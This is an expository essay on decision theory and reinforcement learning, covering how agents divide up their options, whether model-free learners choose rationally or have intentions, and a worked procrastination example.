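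Another of Aronowitz's examples is Hamza, who wants to buy the windows that are safest for birds. He knows that a visible coating protects birds much better than a second pane of glass does, but he compares only single-pane and double-pane windows. Suppose these are the numbers of birds that each type kills in a year:

| Window | Share of the shop's stock | Birds killed |
|---|---|---|
| Double-pane, coated | 1/8 | 1 |
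| Double-pane, uncoated | 3/8 | 9 |
| Single-pane, coated | 1/8 | 2 |
| Single-pane, uncoated | 3/8 | 10 |

If the shop picks a window at random from the type Hamza asks for, a double-pane window will kill 7 birds on average and a single-pane window 8, so he asks for a double-pane one. If he had compared coated and uncoated windows, the averages would have been 1.5 and 9.5, so he would have asked for a coated one. Two buyers with the same knowledge and the same concern for birds can therefore face different problems, and each can choose correctly between the options they consider.

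Aronowitz contrasts this with the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an option's value never depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Jeffrey values an option by averaging over the more specific ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely each is given that option. "Buy a double-pane window" therefore averages 7 deaths whether the agent divides such windows by coating, by colour or not at all. Savage's theory lacks this property. Jeffrey's theory would help Hamza only if he also considered asking for a coated window. But an ideal agent with unlimited computation could consider every option in full detail, so Aronowitz restricts her argument to agents with limited computation.

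A temporal-difference learner lacks even the protection that Jeffrey's theory offers. In the earlier example of two roads that lead to identical-looking junctions, Jeffrey's theory would rank the first road higher because it uses the probability of the reward given the road taken, whereas a one-step learner gives both roads the same value. The learner's states limit the options it considers and also change the values of options it can already tell apart.

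Aronowitz considers the objection that an agent's states merely reflect its values. She imagines three robots in a hedge maze. One trims the hedges, so it needs to represent their height. Another only has to find the way out, so a floor plan is enough. The third clears the paths and needs to represent how heavy the obstacles are. A designer could choose the best states for each robot by working out how well it could plan with them and subtracting a penalty for the computation required. Someone who saw only the states could guess what each robot was for, but the states would add nothing to its goals. Pitis's method also constructs states by starting from the agent's preferences.

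In people, however, the divisions have other sources. Masha's come from values she has given up. Aronowitz also cites an experiment in which French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when someone in a video changed direction, because French tends to use a new verb at that point. Such divisions affect what people do, but one couldn't predict them from what people currently find rewarding, so Aronowitz counts them as a separate part of what people value.

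She adds that it can make sense to keep old divisions for a while, because changing them takes a lot of work. Suppose Masha were a Q-learner and had learned that meat meals are worth 6 on average and dairy meals 4. She couldn't tell from these two numbers whether spicy meals are better than mild ones, so as a model-free learner she would have to start again if she adopted the new division.

Still, an agent may miss a distinction for reasons unrelated to its values. A one-state learner's single state need not express indifference to the future. Sims and colleagues' students had good reason to believe that their past choices didn't matter, so ignoring those choices didn't show that the students cared less about later rewards. Aronowitz accepts that beliefs and errors also shape how people divide possibilities. One way to distinguish these causes is to point out the missing distinction and see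 whether the person uses it. In the money machine experiments, people who learned which hopper sped both up made better choices, which suggests that many of the others hadn't noticed.

Her view also changes what it means for a learner to succeed. She describes Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by how they affect birds. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about them. If so, an agent may sometimes have reason to change its rewards to fit its states. Computer scientists normally ask only whether a learner maximises the rewards it was given, so they would not count this kind of improvement as success.

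### Rational by its own lights

In the addiction example, a one-state learner can settle into a pattern that earns 0.34 a day when it could earn 0.52, which raises the question of whether it has chosen rationally.

By one definition, an agent is rational if it does the best it can with the information it has. *Using reason, again and again* (Dizikes, 2026) describes the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that we should judge the rationality of a person at a moment, not over time. On Hedden's view, inconsistency between a person's choices at different times is not irrational in itself. Someone who buys a gym membership and never uses it may be doing what is best by her preferences at each moment. Her mistake, if she made one, was believing she would go when her past behavior gave her good evidence that she wouldn't.

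Hedden's view fits Loewenstein and colleagues' model, in which a separate self makes each day's choice. Each self may be rational even though they all end up worse off.

Sims and colleagues also defend people who meliorate, but their defence doesn't extend to a one-state Q-learner. Their ideal learner would revise its beliefs about which states it needs if it had enough evidence, while the Q-learner would keep using a single state regardless of the evidence.

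Aronowitz thinks we can also criticise how an agent divides up its options. Hamza fails by his own standard, because he cares about birds and knows that the coating matters. A similar criticism could apply to the one-state learner. It receives 0.9 for taking the drug after a month of abstinence and 0.2 after a month of daily use, and this variation is a sign that its state leaves something out.

The formal results make this criticism more precise. Hutter's theorem does not justify grouping heavy use with abstinence. An agent that counted recent days on the drug, and valued later days almost as much as the present one, could earn at least 0.18 more reward per day. That gain would justify the larger table needed for the count, unless maintaining it reduced reward by more than 0.18 per day.

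But it may be unfair to blame a learner for an error it has no way to find. Rewards within a state can also vary by chance, and a simple Q-learner can't split a state in two to check for a mistake, as a person can, so the criticism belongs to its designer. Zaval and Gureckis's experiment shows that the same can be true of people, since participants chose better or worse depending on which lights the researchers gave them.

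### Does a rational agent have to deliberate?

Some philosophers would deny that a Q-learner acts rationally, even if it has perfect states and the best policy. On their view, a rational agent must act for reasons, and a stored value is not a reason. The philosopher Patrick Butlin took an intermediate position in 2024. He argued that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, but that those which use a model to search through possible futures can do something more, which we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

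The devaluation experiments help explain why a model might matter. A rat that stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the food seems to have pressed it because pressing brought food. A rat that keeps pressing has learned that pressing is good, but its behavior no longer depends on what made pressing good. While the food keeps its value, the two rats may behave identically, so following the best policy doesn't by itself show that an agent has reasons for what it does.

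In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley warns against setting the requirements too high. She argues that animals can have reasons that apply only in particular contexts, even if they lack full conceptual abilities and can't use what they know in every kind of inference. But the animal must be able to make mistakes, and its reasons must form a connected whole. A Q-learner can make mistakes, since its estimates can be wrong and it corrects them. It is less clear that it meets the second condition. A rat that knows what a lever does can combine this knowledge with whether it is hungry, while a Q-value merges the action and its results into a single number.

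Others doubt that rational action requires deliberation. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder point out that people also deliberate for reasons. If every rational act required earlier deliberation, that deliberation would require earlier deliberation too, and so on without end. So some rational acts must happen without deliberation. This argument is compatible with model-free choice being rational, but it doesn't show that a stored value is enough to make a choice rational.

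Deliberation also takes time and effort, so relying on stored values can be sensible when little is at stake, as Kool and colleagues' results suggested. Someone who deliberates carefully can still choose badly if their model is false, like Esponda and Pouzo's worker.

### Intentions without plans

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a model-free agent can have intentions even though it doesn't plan. They compare such an agent to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, fast and intuitive human thought. A trained agent looks up an action for its current state, much as a person recognises a familiar situation and responds without thinking. Ashton and Franklin add that people's habits can be intentional, and that the philosopher Donald Davidson denied that every intentional act follows a process of reasoning.

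They want to know whether artificial agents have intentions because the law defines some wrongs by what the actor intended. Competition law, for example, often forbids conduct intended to drive a company's rivals out of business. If algorithms could not have intentions, these rules could not apply to them.

The comparison with habit has a weakness. It draws on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that an agent must have consciously formed a relevant intention at some time, even if it doesn't think about that intention when it acts. A commuter may take her usual bus without thinking, but she once decided to go to work that way. A Q-learner acquires its habits by trial and error and never makes such a decision.

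A legal definition that Ashton and Franklin quote from Antony Duff also causes difficulty. Under this definition, someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A Q-learner has nothing that clearly corresponds to the belief, because it stores how good an action is, not what the action leads to. Ashton and Franklin say that explaining an agent's intent does require a model.

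An agent that learned without a model may still meet Duff's condition. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network represents where it will push each box, and changing this representation changes what the network does. The representation is much closer to a belief about the results of the network's actions than anything in a Q-table. We therefore can't decide whether an agent has intentions just from knowing that its training was model-free.

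*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference paper, defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. This definition would also count such a network as planning if its routes are predictions of what its moves will do. The paper's evidence includes multi-stage tasks in which people's first choices reflect how likely each choice is to lead to each later stage. Akam and colleagues' objection to the two-step task also applies to this evidence, because a model-free learner with suitable states can produce the same pattern after enough practice.

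The paper uses this definition to criticise the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts reasoning about how to do it. The paper argues that if planning is simulation, an agent chooses its ends and means together.

### The task that can wait until tomorrow

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) defends Bratman's view and argues that even model-based reinforcement learning leaves something out. Its example is an unpleasant task that someone must do before Friday. She can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but delay makes it more likely that something will prevent her from doing it. People can decide to do such a task early in the week and then do it. According to the paper, they do this by remembering an intention and not reconsidering it at every opportunity, whereas a reinforcement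 learner is always deciding what to do next.

A numerical example helps show when an intention would make a difference. Suppose she loses 4 units of utility by doing the task and 20 by missing the deadline, and each day's delay brings a 5 per cent chance that she will be unable to do the task. She counts any loss on the present day double. On Sunday, she expects to lose 4 if she does the task on Monday and 4.8 if she leaves it until Tuesday, so she plans to do it on Monday. On Monday, doing the task counts as a loss of 8 and waiting until Tuesday still counts as an expected loss of 4.8, so she puts it off. The same happens every day until Thursday, when she does the task if she still can.

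| Daily chance of being prevented | Cost on Monday of doing it now | Expected cost if she will do it on Tuesday | Expected cost if she will wait until Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 8 | 5.6 | 8.3 |

A naive chooser expects to do the task on Tuesday, so she delays at either level of risk. A sophisticated chooser knows that if she waits, she won't do it until Thursday, so when the risk is 10 per cent she does it on Monday. A learner that weighted costs in the same way and learned from its own past delays could reach the same result by trial and error, without any intention.

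The paper considers a similar explanation, in which the agent calculates the growing risk of delay, and rejects it as inadequate. The example suggests that the explanation works in some cases but not all. At 5 per cent, even the sophisticated chooser puts the task off until Thursday and has a 14 per cent chance of missing the deadline. She would do better by Sunday's standards if she could form an intention and keep to it.

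The paper also rejects the suggestion that if the agent does the task early, it wasn't burdensome after all, because that would explain away the temptation she has to resist. Another proposal is that she rehearses the whole sequence until it becomes a single unit, but the paper finds this inadequate too.

A designer could try to give a learner something like an intention by including "has resolved to do it on Monday" in its state and adding a penalty for breaking the resolution. With a penalty of 1, which counts double on the day it is incurred, waiting until Thursday would cost 8.3 at the lower risk, and the sophisticated learner would do the task on Monday. But this learner still compares the costs when Monday comes and would delay if the penalty were slightly smaller. On Bratman's view, an intention is meant to spare the agent from making that comparison again.

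Whether she should keep to her intention is a further question. Strotz thought it irrational to follow an old plan that no longer looks best, and on Hedden's view she has no obvious reason to defer to her Sunday self. A Q-learner with a constant γ and a complete state doesn't have this conflict once its estimates have converged.
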